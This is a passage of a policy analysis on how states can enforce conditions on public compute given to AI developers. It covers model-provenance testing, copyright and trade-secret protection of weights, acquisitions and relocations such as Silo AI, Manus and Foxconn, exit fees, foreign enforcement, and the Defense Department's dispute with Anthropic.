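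A false-positive rate of one per cent is low for checking a single suspect, but in a search it can produce as many false accusations as correct ones. Suppose a state tests 1,000 published models, of which ten descend from the one it paid for. It would find about nine of them and falsely accuse about ten others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to control such errors across a list of candidates. With 50 candidates, two of them related, the method's lists included both related models 96 per cent of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

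Closely related models are harder to tell apart. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports rankings of possible starting models for five models that DeepSeek had trained from other companies' models. The true starting model ranked first for only one and second for the other four, usually behind a related model from the same company. This could matter if a developer had two similar models and had trained only one of them on public compute.

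Distillation is the hardest kind of derivation to prove. The weight tests classify a distilled model as independent because it started from different random weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself to find which candidate teacher's outputs have become more predictable to it.

| | What the tester needs | Derived models found | False alarms |
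|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 69 of 69 related pairs | The tester sets the rate, if nobody has disguised the weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | The original model and answers from the suspect | 87.8% of related pairs | 1% |
| Rawat and colleagues | Candidate teachers' outputs, the suspect's word probabilities and an earlier version of the suspect | 13 of 19 distilled models | 0 of 19 if the tester had calibrated the test on the same teacher, 5 of 19 if not |

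Rawat and colleagues could no longer identify a teacher model at all when they had only its final answers and not its written reasoning. A state that holds a deposited copy of the covered model can avoid this problem by generating the reasoning itself. The state also needs such a copy for the other two tests.

Another approach is to mark a model's outputs in advance, so that any model trained on them picks up a detectable pattern. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) and *Watermark Basins* (2026) both describe such methods, and in the tests in *Watermark Basins*, the rate of false accusations matched the rate the testers had chosen. Marks would help a public host catch an outsider who trained a model on its model's answers, but they would do little against the developer, which can run its own copy without them.

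A positive test also proves less than a clause may require. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher model after a student model had trained on 32 examples, so a match doesn't show that a developer passed a threshold of 100 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the sole basis for enforcement, and they didn't test it on developers trying to evade it. A sensible award would let a positive result trigger an audit in which the developer must produce its training records.

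### What protects weights against a stranger

Proof of descent helps only if the state has a legal claim against the holder. Copyright would be the obvious one, because it binds people who never signed anything. Open-source licences depend on it, since someone who breaks the licence loses permission to copy the work and the owner can sue for infringement.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect model weights in the United States. The law protects what a human author creates, but a training program sets the individual weights, and engineers only choose the data and methods. Copyright also excludes systems and methods of operation, and weights are largely functional. The best counterargument is that courts protect object code, the binary form of a program, which people cannot easily read either. Henderson and Lemley reply that a programmer wrote the source code that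 was converted into object code, while nobody wrote the weights. Their argument is persuasive, but it is a prediction about what courts will do. As of 2025, no model maker had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use.

Copyright law may also block some contract claims. US courts disagree about whether a company can use a contract to restrict the copying of material that copyright doesn't protect. Terms that forbid customers from building competing models are the most vulnerable to this challenge, while terms against harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable.

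Later writers have mostly gone further in the same direction. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that copyright law leaves such material unprotected on purpose, so courts should hesitate before letting standard contracts recreate the missing right. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, discuss voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. These criticisms concern terms that companies write for their own benefit and impose on customers, so they have less force against an award that a government and a developer negotiated for a public purpose. But they could weaken the licences through which the developer passes on its duties, because those licences would look much like the terms the critics attack.

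Trade secret law applies to third parties if they knew or should have known that someone obtained the secret improperly. In the US, a licensee can sue as well as the owner, so a state that took a licence at the start might be able to bring the case itself. However, the law doesn't prohibit independent discovery or reverse engineering, and protection ends once the developer publishes the weights.

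If a thief sells secret weights to a rival, the developer and perhaps the state can bring a claim against the rival. The state probably has no claim against a stranger who downloads published weights from a site where someone else has reposted them without their licence, even if that licence forbids military use. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers regularly repost models under different terms. They would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, since a statute binds the stranger regardless of the licence.

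### Silo AI and AMD

Silo AI, a Finnish company, helped build the Poro and Viking families of open models on the LUMI supercomputer. Poro began with Finnish and English, and Viking is for the Nordic languages. Silo AI's *Poro 34B Model Card* describes a model with 34 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens with compute "generously provided" by CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI. Silo AI made the model with a research group at the University of Turku and a European research project. Poro 34B and Viking are both released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

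The partners presented the work as a European project. Their launch announcement, *Poro* (2023), now on the website of the buyer, AMD, gave "European digital sovereignty" as an aim and mentioned a record amount of compute. Silo AI's chief executive, Peter Sarlin, said in The Next Web (2024) that such models would help European companies create value that stays in Europe.

The American chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Silo AI in July 2024 and completed the purchase on 12 August for about $665 million in cash (AMD, 2024). AMD already knew the work well. It made LUMI's chips, and its *Europe's Open Language Model Poro* lists AMD among those thanked for providing computing resources and technical support.

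The model card doesn't set out CSC's access terms, so it is unclear whether they addressed a sale. Nothing suggests that Silo AI or AMD broke any of them. The public still has what it paid for, since anyone can use Poro and Viking under their irrevocable licence.

A repayment clause would hardly have affected the deal. By the rule of thumb used earlier for training compute, Poro 34B needed roughly 1.1 million GPU hours. At $2.50 an hour, that is about $3 million, less than half of 1 per cent of the purchase price. A clause requiring consent to a sale could have let Finland or the EU ask AMD for commitments, such as keeping the research team in Finland or publishing the next models too.

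AMD's new subsidiary did carry on with open models. Its next one, Poro 2, from March 2025, is built on Meta's Llama, according to the European Open Source AI Index. It isn't derived from the first Poro's weights, so a duty covering models derived from those weights wouldn't have applied to it. A state that wants its conditions to cover a team's future models has to attach the duty to the company as well as to the weights.

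Public compute also continued after the sale. In May 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open European models, announced an allocation on LUMI. Sarlin, by then chief executive of AMD Silo AI, was one of the project's two leaders. CSC or the EU could have used that allocation to ask AMD for new commitments.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

A buyer can get most of what it wants from a developer without buying the company, by licensing its technology and hiring the people who built it. The company continues to exist under its old owners.

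In December 2025 Nvidia made such a deal with Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, for a reported $20 billion, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and another executive, Sunny Madra. Groq still operates independently, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that officials were examining whether the companies had structured the deal this way to avoid an antitrust review. Nvidia says the deal supports innovation.

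A much smaller deal followed in October 2026, when Apple disclosed that it was hiring staff and licensing intellectual property from Huxe, a personalised audio startup that had recently shut down, according to *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Acqui-Hires Team And Licenses Technology* (Scott, 2026). Neither startup is known to have received public compute, but a developer that had could make the same kind of deal without triggering most change-of-control clauses.

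| Event that triggers the clause | Sale of the shares | Sale of the assets | Non-exclusive licence plus hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gains more than half of the votes | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| The company sells substantially all its assets | Doesn't apply | Applies | Doesn't apply, because the company still owns them |
| The company grants an exclusive licence to the weights | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
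| The company gives anyone a copy of the weights outside its ordinary sales | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies if the licence includes the weights |
| One employer hires a third of the research staff within a year | Doesn't apply | Applies if the staff move too | Applies |

An award therefore needs several of these triggers. It can't simply forbid the staff to leave, because people are free to change jobs and some places, including California, refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. The state can use the licence instead, since the buyer has to sign that:

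> Every licence the developer grants to its technology must end if, within twelve months, the licensee hires at least five of the developer's research staff and at least a third of the total, unless the licensee first accepts the conditions of this award in writing.

The minimum of five keeps the clause from applying to a tiny startup that loses two engineers to a customer. The clause would make a buyer in Nvidia's position choose between accepting the conditions and losing the licence. The state could not use it to bind a buyer that wants only the people and can rebuild the technology without a licence.

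## Whether a state can reach a developer that moves abroad

A developer can also leave the country without selling anything. The company that signed the award contract still owes whatever it promised, but its money, staff and servers may now be in a country where the awarding state has no police or courts.

### What moves and what stays

A company often moves by creating a new parent abroad that takes over its shares. The owners can then transfer the original company's valuable parts one at a time. The first four rows below list what can leave, and the last four list what may stay.

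| | How easily it moves | What can reach it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company seat | Within weeks or months | A clause requiring the state's consent | The state may have only a claim for money |
| Staff | Within months, if they get visas | Lower charges for companies that keep jobs at home | Most states can't stop people from leaving |
| Weights | Within minutes | Export controls or custody | A copy may leave no trace |
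| Revenue | As soon as another company sends the invoices | Royalties that cover the whole corporate group | The state needs the foreign companies' accounts |
| Founders' citizenship | Rarely changes | Criminal law and, in some countries, exit bans | Breaking a grant condition is rarely a crime |
| Remaining subsidiaries | Slowly | Court orders and seizure | They may own very little |
| Customers | They stay where they are | Market rules, such as the EU's AI Act | The market has to be large enough to matter |
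| Bank accounts | Within days | Freezing orders and set-off | The state has to act before the money leaves |

Under Israel's innovation law, a company that owes royalties on a state-funded product still owes them if its parent or a sister company earns the income (Israel Innovation Authority, 2025).

### Manus

China reached a company that had already moved abroad, though not by enforcing a grant. Butterfly Effect, a startup with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched an AI agent called Manus in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that the company may have moved because US rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, or because US export controls keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

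By December Manus had annualised revenue of more than $100 million, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March, officials called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, Quartz reported, citing Reuters.

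On 27 April China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the law firm O'Melveny, concludes that the agency used its power to review foreign investments on national security grounds, and that it had never before used this power to undo a completed deal. China's export-control and data rules would not have let the agency reverse a change of ownership. The order referred to the Manus "project" and named no legal entity, which made the company's Singapore address less important.

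By then Meta had paid for Manus, the startup's investors had received their money, and its staff worked for Meta. In June Meta cut Manus off from its internal data and told Meta employees to stop using the product, while Manus's founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they generated since the purchase, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By 3 September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

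China didn't need a promise from Manus to act, and no public evidence suggests that the company had received state compute. Grant-givers can learn less from the case than its outcome suggests, because the move to Singapore went ahead and China acted only after a well-known foreign company had announced a purchase. If a developer moved quietly and stayed independent, investment reviewers would have no purchase to reverse.

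China's control over the founders probably also helped, though nobody outside the talks can say how much. Meta had its own reason to comply, since advertisers based in China brought it about $18 billion in 2024, roughly a ninth of its revenue.

China has since extended its powers over people. Rules in force since 15 September let officials stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes the new rules as violating the internationally protected right to leave a country. Courts in democracies can take away a suspect's passport in a criminal case, but they would be very unlikely to do so over a company's breach of a condition on its compute.

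Even China could not reverse everything when it ordered Meta to return Manus. Meta's engineers had worked alongside the Manus team for months, and the order could not remove what they had learned about its product.

### Investment screening and export controls

Other countries can also block foreign purchases. In Britain, a buyer must get approval before taking more than a quarter of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can review a licence or sale of technology too, and in 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment can force a sale years after a purchase, as it did in 2019 when it made the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr sell the company. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 that every member state must screen foreign investment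 in areas such as AI.

Screening requires a foreign buyer. If American founders put a Singapore parent above their own company and keep control of the parent, the US committee generally has nothing to review. Officials also can't properly use screening just because a developer published its model late, since the purpose of screening is to protect national security.

Export controls apply to model weights, whoever owns them. In January 2025 the United States introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers computing power, so it doesn't replace the January 2025 rule on weights. General rules still forbid some transfers, such as those to companies on the US government's restricted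 list or for use in weapons of mass destruction.

The 2025 rule would have done little for most public compute programmes. Its threshold was almost 280 times the compute needed to train the earlier example's 30-billion-weight model. It also exempted published weights, so it could not have supported a condition on an open model.

### Israel's charge for moving know-how abroad

Israel has a rule much closer to a condition on public compute. A company that developed technology with a state grant needs approval to transfer the know-how abroad, and normally has to pay. The Israel Innovation Authority's 2024 guide to these payments gives the formula:

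payment = P × g / (R + g) − r

- P is the sale price of the know-how;
- g is the total of the state's grants;
- R is what the company itself spent on the research and development;
- r is the royalties it has already paid to the state.

The state's share of the price therefore matches its share of the costs. Before royalties are subtracted, the payment must be between one and six times the grants. The upper limit falls to three times if the buyer commits to keeping the research jobs in Israel for at least three years. The guide's examples all use a grant of $1 million, company spending of $9 million and royalties of $200,000, and leave out interest.

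| Sale price | The state's tenth | After the limits | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $0.8 million |
| $17 million | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.5 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $6 million | $5.8 million |
| $100 million, with jobs kept in Israel | $10 million | $3 million | $2.8 million |

The charge falls as the technology ages. Starting four years after the funded work ends, the part above the original grant shrinks by a seventh each year until it reaches zero at ten years. In the $17 million case, the company would owe $1.1 million after seven years and $0.8 million after ten. AI models lose value much faster, so a compute programme would need a shorter schedule.

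The approval takes effect only once the state has received the full amount, which the buyer may pay. The state therefore doesn't have to pursue a company that has already left. Anyone who transfers the know-how without a required approval faces up to three years in prison. This penalty matters most to founders who still live in Israel or want to visit.

A sale of shares doesn't count as a transfer if the know-how stays where it is, but a foreign buyer that acquires a significant stake has to sign an undertaking to the authority. An older guide by the law firm FBC puts the threshold for a significant stake at 5 per cent. It also says that a company that promised to keep jobs had to keep employing 75 per cent of its research staff in Israel, and that officials could demand security for the difference between three and six times the grant.

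Companies do pay to transfer know-how abroad. The authority's English summary reports that the median startup that did so between 2005 and 2024 repaid less than 1.5 times its grants (Israel Innovation Authority). That figure can't include companies that moved know-how secretly or avoided grants because of the rule. An adviser quoted in Daily Tax Report: International (2018) warned that an exit fee of up to six times the grant "could kill a deal".

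Israel responded by lowering the fee for large multinationals, which can now license funded know-how to their own companies abroad for 5 per cent of the funded company's licence revenue, up to 1.5 times the grant plus interest. If the group breaks the licence conditions, the authority can charge the full exit fee, according to FBC.

A state without such a law could put a similar charge in its contracts. BIRD (2025), a fund that supports joint US–Israeli projects, requires full repayment after a breach, a change of control or an outright sale. The amount due rises from 100 per cent of the award after one year to 150 per cent from the fifth year.

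All these charges depend on the size of the grant, so they have little effect on a very successful company. Even six times the estimated value of Poro 34B's compute would have been less than 3 per cent of what AMD paid for Silo AI.

### The EU's right to object

Some Horizon Europe calls give the EU the four-year right to object mentioned earlier, which lets it refuse a transfer instead of charging for it. The right covers transfers of ownership and exclusive licences to organisations in non-EU countries that haven't joined the programme.

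Before transferring results, the recipient has to notify the granting authority, identify the results and the new owner, and assess the likely effect on EU interests. The authority then has 60 days to object or set conditions, and the transfer can't go ahead in the meantime. A company with a trusted foreign partner can ask for a waiver in advance.

The Horizon grant clause suits a planned sale of a model, because a buyer's lawyers will ask about such restrictions. But it doesn't cover a non-exclusive licence, even one that comes with a full copy of the weights, or a company that moves its own offices and keeps ownership. If a recipient ignores an objection, the authority can reduce its grant, which again leaves the state trying to recover money. Public compute awarded outside a Horizon grant would need its own version of the clause, preferably one that covers any copy of the weights.

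### Pursuing a claim abroad

Suppose a developer owes $50 million under its compute agreement and has moved everything to Singapore. If the agreement provides for arbitration, the state takes its claim to a panel of private arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. The state then asks a court in Singapore, or anywhere else the developer has assets, to enforce the decision.

More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions, such as an unfair procedure or a conflict with basic public policy. A court enforcing an award doesn't reconsider whether the developer broke its promise. It can seize the developer's bank accounts or order its customers to pay the state what they owe the developer. Arbitration is therefore usually the better choice for a compute agreement, although some countries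 limit their agencies' power to agree to it.

The state can instead sue at home and ask a foreign court to recognise the judgment. A 2005 Hague convention makes this easier when the contract gives one country's courts exclusive authority. The EU, Britain and Singapore have joined the convention; the United States has signed but not ratified it. The convention lets the foreign court refuse to recognise damages beyond the actual loss.

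Courts are much less willing to enforce another state's penalties, because they treat punishment as an exercise of government power, which ends at the border. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court asked whether a foreign law was meant to punish an offence against the public or to compensate an injured person. Under that test, a court is more likely to enforce a state's claim for the price of its compute, which resembles any unpaid supplier's claim, than a demand for ten times the price, which looks like punishment.

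Putting an obligation in a contract doesn't always make it enforceable abroad. In *United States v Inkley* (1989), a man facing fraud charges in Florida had signed a bond promising to pay if he didn't return for trial. He stayed in Britain, and the US government won a civil judgment for the money. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce it because the bond's real purpose was to make the criminal process work. British law also bars courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiplied damages, so triple damages under the US False Claims Act would be hard to collect there.

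Courts have also traditionally refused to collect foreign taxes. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords rejected India's tax claim against a company that was being wound up in England. Israel's law lets officials collect exit payments in the same way as taxes. This gives them strong powers within Israel, but a foreign court might treat the payments as taxes and refuse to enforce them. A state can avoid this problem by demanding payment before the transfer.

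Even a state that wins a case abroad usually gets only money. A tribunal can order a developer to delete its copies of the weights, but someone would still have to check every server to confirm the deletion.

### An exit payment, a bond or a ban

The state can charge a fee for transferring a model abroad, hold a bond in the country that the developer forfeits if the model is moved abroad, or forbid the transfer. Suppose a startup receives $5 million of compute and spends $45 million of its own money. There is a one in four chance that a foreign buyer will offer $120 million for the model when the best domestic offer is $100 million.

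Under Israel's formula, with no earlier royalties, the startup would pay $12 million and still sell abroad. A $5 million bond would cost it $500,000 over five years at the earlier rate of 2 per cent a year, and it would lose the bond if it sold abroad. A ban would cost it the extra $20 million the foreign buyer offered. The table compares these costs, averaged over the chance of a foreign offer, with the effect on a multinational that received $50 million of compute and would gain $1 billion by moving the model.

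| | Average cost to the startup | Effect on the multinational |
|---|---|---|
| Exit payment | $3 million | It pays at most $300 million and moves the model |
| Bond equal to the allocation | $1.75 million | It loses $50 million and moves the model |
| Ban on transfer | $5 million | It stays only if it expects the state to notice and impose a large enough sanction |

The bond is the cheapest option for the startup here, if it can get one. The exit payment costs the startup nothing unless it sells abroad, and by then a buyer has the money to cover it. Under Israel's cheaper licence for multinationals, the large company would pay at most $75 million before interest.

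Only the ban could keep the multinational's model in the country, and the sanction would have to affect business that the company can't move. If it earned $500 million a year in profit from local customers, losing that market for three years would cost it $1.5 billion, or about $1.22 billion today at the earlier discount factor of 0.9. That loss would deter a transfer that gained the company $1 billion now if the state punished more than 82 per cent of such breaches. But the state would need a law allowing it to close the market, and a way to notice when an employee copies a file from one of the company's offices to another.

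## Whether governments enforce against developers they depend on

A state may choose not to act on a breach even when it has proof and a court would enforce its claim. In the deterrence test, this reluctance lowers q, the chance of enforcement.

The agency that would punish a developer is usually the one that chose it. The agency wants a working model in return for its money, and a developer that has to repay $50 million may never finish one. Ministers may have praised the company in public, so announcing a breach means admitting they chose badly. Other departments may already use the developer's products and would have to replace them. Officials may also fear the company will move to a country that offers more chips and fewer conditions.

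Some of these are good reasons. If a health service runs on the model, patients could lose more from the punishment than from the breach. But developers can see these reasons too and plan accordingly. Naver was back in a state project less than eight months after its exclusion.

### Rescues and empty threats

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a similar problem in state-owned companies. A company with what he called a "soft budget constraint" expects the state to cover its losses, so it takes less care to avoid them. In Hungarian manufacturing in the early 1980s, most companies that lost money before taxes and subsidies showed a profit after them.

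Dewatripont and Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that a lender can end up rescuing a borrower even when the lender cares only about money. Suppose a state gives a developer $50 million of compute. The developer misses its deadline for publishing the model and asks for another $20 million to finish it. The finished model would be worth $30 million to the public. The first $50 million has already been spent, so officials compare $20 million with $30 million and approve the request. The public pays $70 million for a model worth $30 million. A developer that expected a refusal might have planned the project better or never started it.

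A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that such a threat works only if the person making it has arranged to have no choice later. Suppose a state could recover $50 million from a developer, but the company would then close, costing the public $80 million in lost services and jobs. Enforcement would leave the state $30 million worse off, and a developer that knows this has reason to doubt the state will enforce.

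Forgiving a breach costs the state more when other developers see it. If each of them becomes 10 percentage points more likely to commit a breach that would cost the state $25 million, forgiveness adds an expected cost of $2.5 million for every developer that sees it.

| Other developers in the programme | State's net result from enforcing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$30 million |
| 5 | −$17.5 million |
| 12 | 0 |
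| 20 | +$20 million |
| 40 | +$70 million |

A government that backs a single national champion will therefore find it hardest to punish a developer. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge chose a single consortium, while South Korea's ministry still had three strong teams when it excluded Naver. A state can raise q before any breach by supporting enough developers that it can do without one of them.

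### How often governments recover subsidies

The best evidence on enforcement comes from older subsidies, mostly tax credits and grants for creating jobs. *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012), published by the subsidy-tracking group Good Jobs First, examined 238 American state programmes. Of these, 178 (75 per cent) had some penalty for companies that broke their commitments. Companies had to report their results in 215 programmes, but in 67 of those the agency didn't check the reports independently.

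The study counted the penalties that states had written, not how often they collected them. Figures on collection are scarcer, partly because many agencies don't publish what they recover. For federal grants, FAS quotes an assessment that agencies take money back over procedural faults but "almost never withhold federal funds" when a recipient breaks the substantive requirements. This is a judgement rather than a measured rate, but it is plausible because an accountant can prove a procedural fault, and correcting it rarely ends the project. By the same logic, an agency would be more likely to punish a developer for failing to provide an invoice than for failing to deliver a model.

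States sometimes settle for part of what they could claim. Ohio gave General Motors more than $60 million in tax credits on the condition that it keep its Lordstown car plant running until the late 2020s, but GM closed the plant in 2019. Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, argued for full repayment. In September 2020, the state's Tax Credit Authority asked for $28 million, plus $12 million of investment in the local area. By then GM and a partner were building a large battery factory nearby, so Ohio had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

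International lending offers a more direct test of whether political ties lower q. *The Political Economy of Conditionality* (Kilby, 2009) studied World Bank loans with conditions on economic policy. Poor economic performance slowed payments much less for countries that were politically close to the United States, as measured by their votes at the United Nations. Borrowing governments differ from AI companies in many ways, but a lender that needs the borrower for something else faces a similar problem.

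### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In November 2017 Wisconsin signed a contract with Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, for a factory that would make large display screens. Foxconn planned to invest up to $10 billion and create 13,000 jobs, and the state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits. At the groundbreaking in June 2018, President Trump called the project the eighth wonder of the world.

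The state would pay the credits only after Foxconn had hired people and invested money, and only if it met a minimum number of jobs each year. Foxconn missed the first minimum, 260 jobs by the end of 2018. For 2019 it needed 520 and claimed 550, but the state's development agency counted only 281 that qualified. In October 2020 the agency refused to pay and also pointed out that Foxconn wasn't building the factory described in the contract.

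The two sides signed new terms in April 2021. Foxconn could earn up to $80 million by investing $672 million and creating 1,454 jobs. The new terms cut the maximum subsidy by 97 per cent, and the maximum per job from about $219,000 to $55,000.

Wisconsin therefore did enforce its terms against a company that a president had celebrated. Two things made this easier than punishing a breach of a compute award. The state still had its money, so it only had to refuse a payment. And the governor by then, Tony Evers, had defeated the governor who signed the deal, so his reputation depended little on it. A new government can raise q in the same way for a compute programme, but a state can't plan for a change of government to come when it is needed.

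The money spent before Foxconn had met its obligations is a closer match for compute. State and local governments had already put hundreds of millions of dollars into land, roads and water pipes, and the new contract couldn't recover that money. The village of Mount Pleasant had some protection because Foxconn had promised to pay property tax as if its site were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it built there. The village could collect this tax without proving that Foxconn had broken its promise about the factory.

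### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic in 2026 shows that a government can act harshly against a developer whose products it uses. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the department made a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

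On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

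Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those that needed time to switch up to six months. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations came in early March, under two laws.

The government still wanted Anthropic's products. The day after Hegseth signed one of the designations, a senior defence official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model.

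The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also found that the designation before her broke the law it relied on. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that designation reasonable given Anthropic's refusal and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

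Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Anthropic was a supplier whose existing terms contained the two restrictions, and the department wanted to change those terms. Anthropic had not broken a condition of a grant, so the case is weak evidence of how often a government punishes a proven breach. It is better evidence of how exclusion can affect a company and how severely a government can act.

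On the second point, Lin distinguished between a government's "sovereign power" and its "contractual power". Courts give a government more freedom when it ends a contract or declines to award one, and Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but treated ordering other companies to stay away from Anthropic as a use of sovereign power. Refusing a developer its next compute allocation is much closer to choosing a supplier, although American officials may not do even that simply to punish criticism.

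### What exclusion cost Anthropic

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the announcements. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US drug regulator. Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue related to defence contractors, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and of customers delaying or abandoning purchases.

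The company still grew, with revenue rising to $17 billion for July to September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Lin had suspended most of the measures in March, within a month of the first announcement, so this growth doesn't show that exclusion is harmless. But the threat didn't get the department what it wanted, because Anthropic risked billions of dollars rather than drop two restrictions it considered essential to its purpose. In the deterrence test, G therefore has to include whatever a developer values, not just money.

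Public compute gives a state far less leverage. Britain's offer of supercomputer access to startups and spinouts is worth about £20 million a year, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. Anthropic, a much larger company than the offer was designed for, took in that much revenue in less than four hours in the third quarter of 2026. It had also committed to $895.4 billion of compute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

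### Making enforcement more likely

Under an automatic trigger, the penalty for a breach takes effect unless officials act to stop it. Suppose an award provides that the last tranche lapses on 1 June unless the developer has published the model file listed in an annex. Officials who want to forgive a missed deadline then have to sign a waiver, whereas under an ordinary clause they can forgive it by doing nothing. Wisconsin's job minimums had an automatic trigger of this kind. The two sides can still rewrite the contract, so the award should require the agency to get outside approval for any waiver or amendment and to publish its reasons.

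A separate enforcement body can help because it didn't choose the developer and won't get the credit if the project succeeds. Dewatripont and Maskin reached a related conclusion about lending, that splitting a loan among several lenders makes a rescue harder to arrange. Ohio's attorney general, who doesn't award the state's subsidies, has to report every year on whether recipients kept their commitments. But the attorney general can only give an opinion on what the state should do. In the GM case, Attorney General Yost asked for full repayment, and the Tax Credit Authority chose less than half. An enforcer for compute awards would need the power to impose sanctions itself and a budget that the sponsoring ministry can't cut.

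Published findings make it harder for a sponsor to pretend it didn't know about a breach, and they inform other agencies. FAS proposes that the online marketplaces used by federal grant-makers show an applicant's audit and enforcement history. The enforcer should let the developer respond before publishing its findings, because a false accusation could cost a startup its next round of funding. FAS also suggests that agencies consider a procedure for recipients to dispute sanctions.

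Smaller sanctions can deter more than large ones if officials are more willing to use them. If officials would demand full repayment of $50 million after one detected breach in ten, the expected cost of a detected breach to the developer is $5 million. If they would withhold a $10 million tranche after eight in ten, the expected cost is $8 million. The state can then increase the sanction each time the developer repeats the breach. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation for generations usually punished a first offence lightly and later ones more heavily. Graduated sanctions depend on good detection, however, and neighbours who share a canal can watch each other far more closely than a ministry can watch a developer. Such sanctions also do little to deter a breach worth $200 million,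 because a developer needs to commit it only once.

### Trivial breaches and changing terms

Critics object that automatic rules punish developers who have done little harm. Suppose a programme has 100 developers, and in one year 20 of them file a report late and two secretly sell their model weights. A rule that ends support after any breach would remove all 20 late filers but leave the two sellers in the programme until they were caught. Officials would soon grant waivers routinely, developers would come to expect them, and enforcement would be no stricter than under the discretion the rule replaced.

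A state can avoid most of this by using automatic triggers only for serious breaches that anyone can verify, such as a failure to publish the model within 60 days of the deadline. The developer could pay a small daily charge for a late report. The enforcement body should decide on conditions that need judgement, such as whether a safety test was thorough enough.

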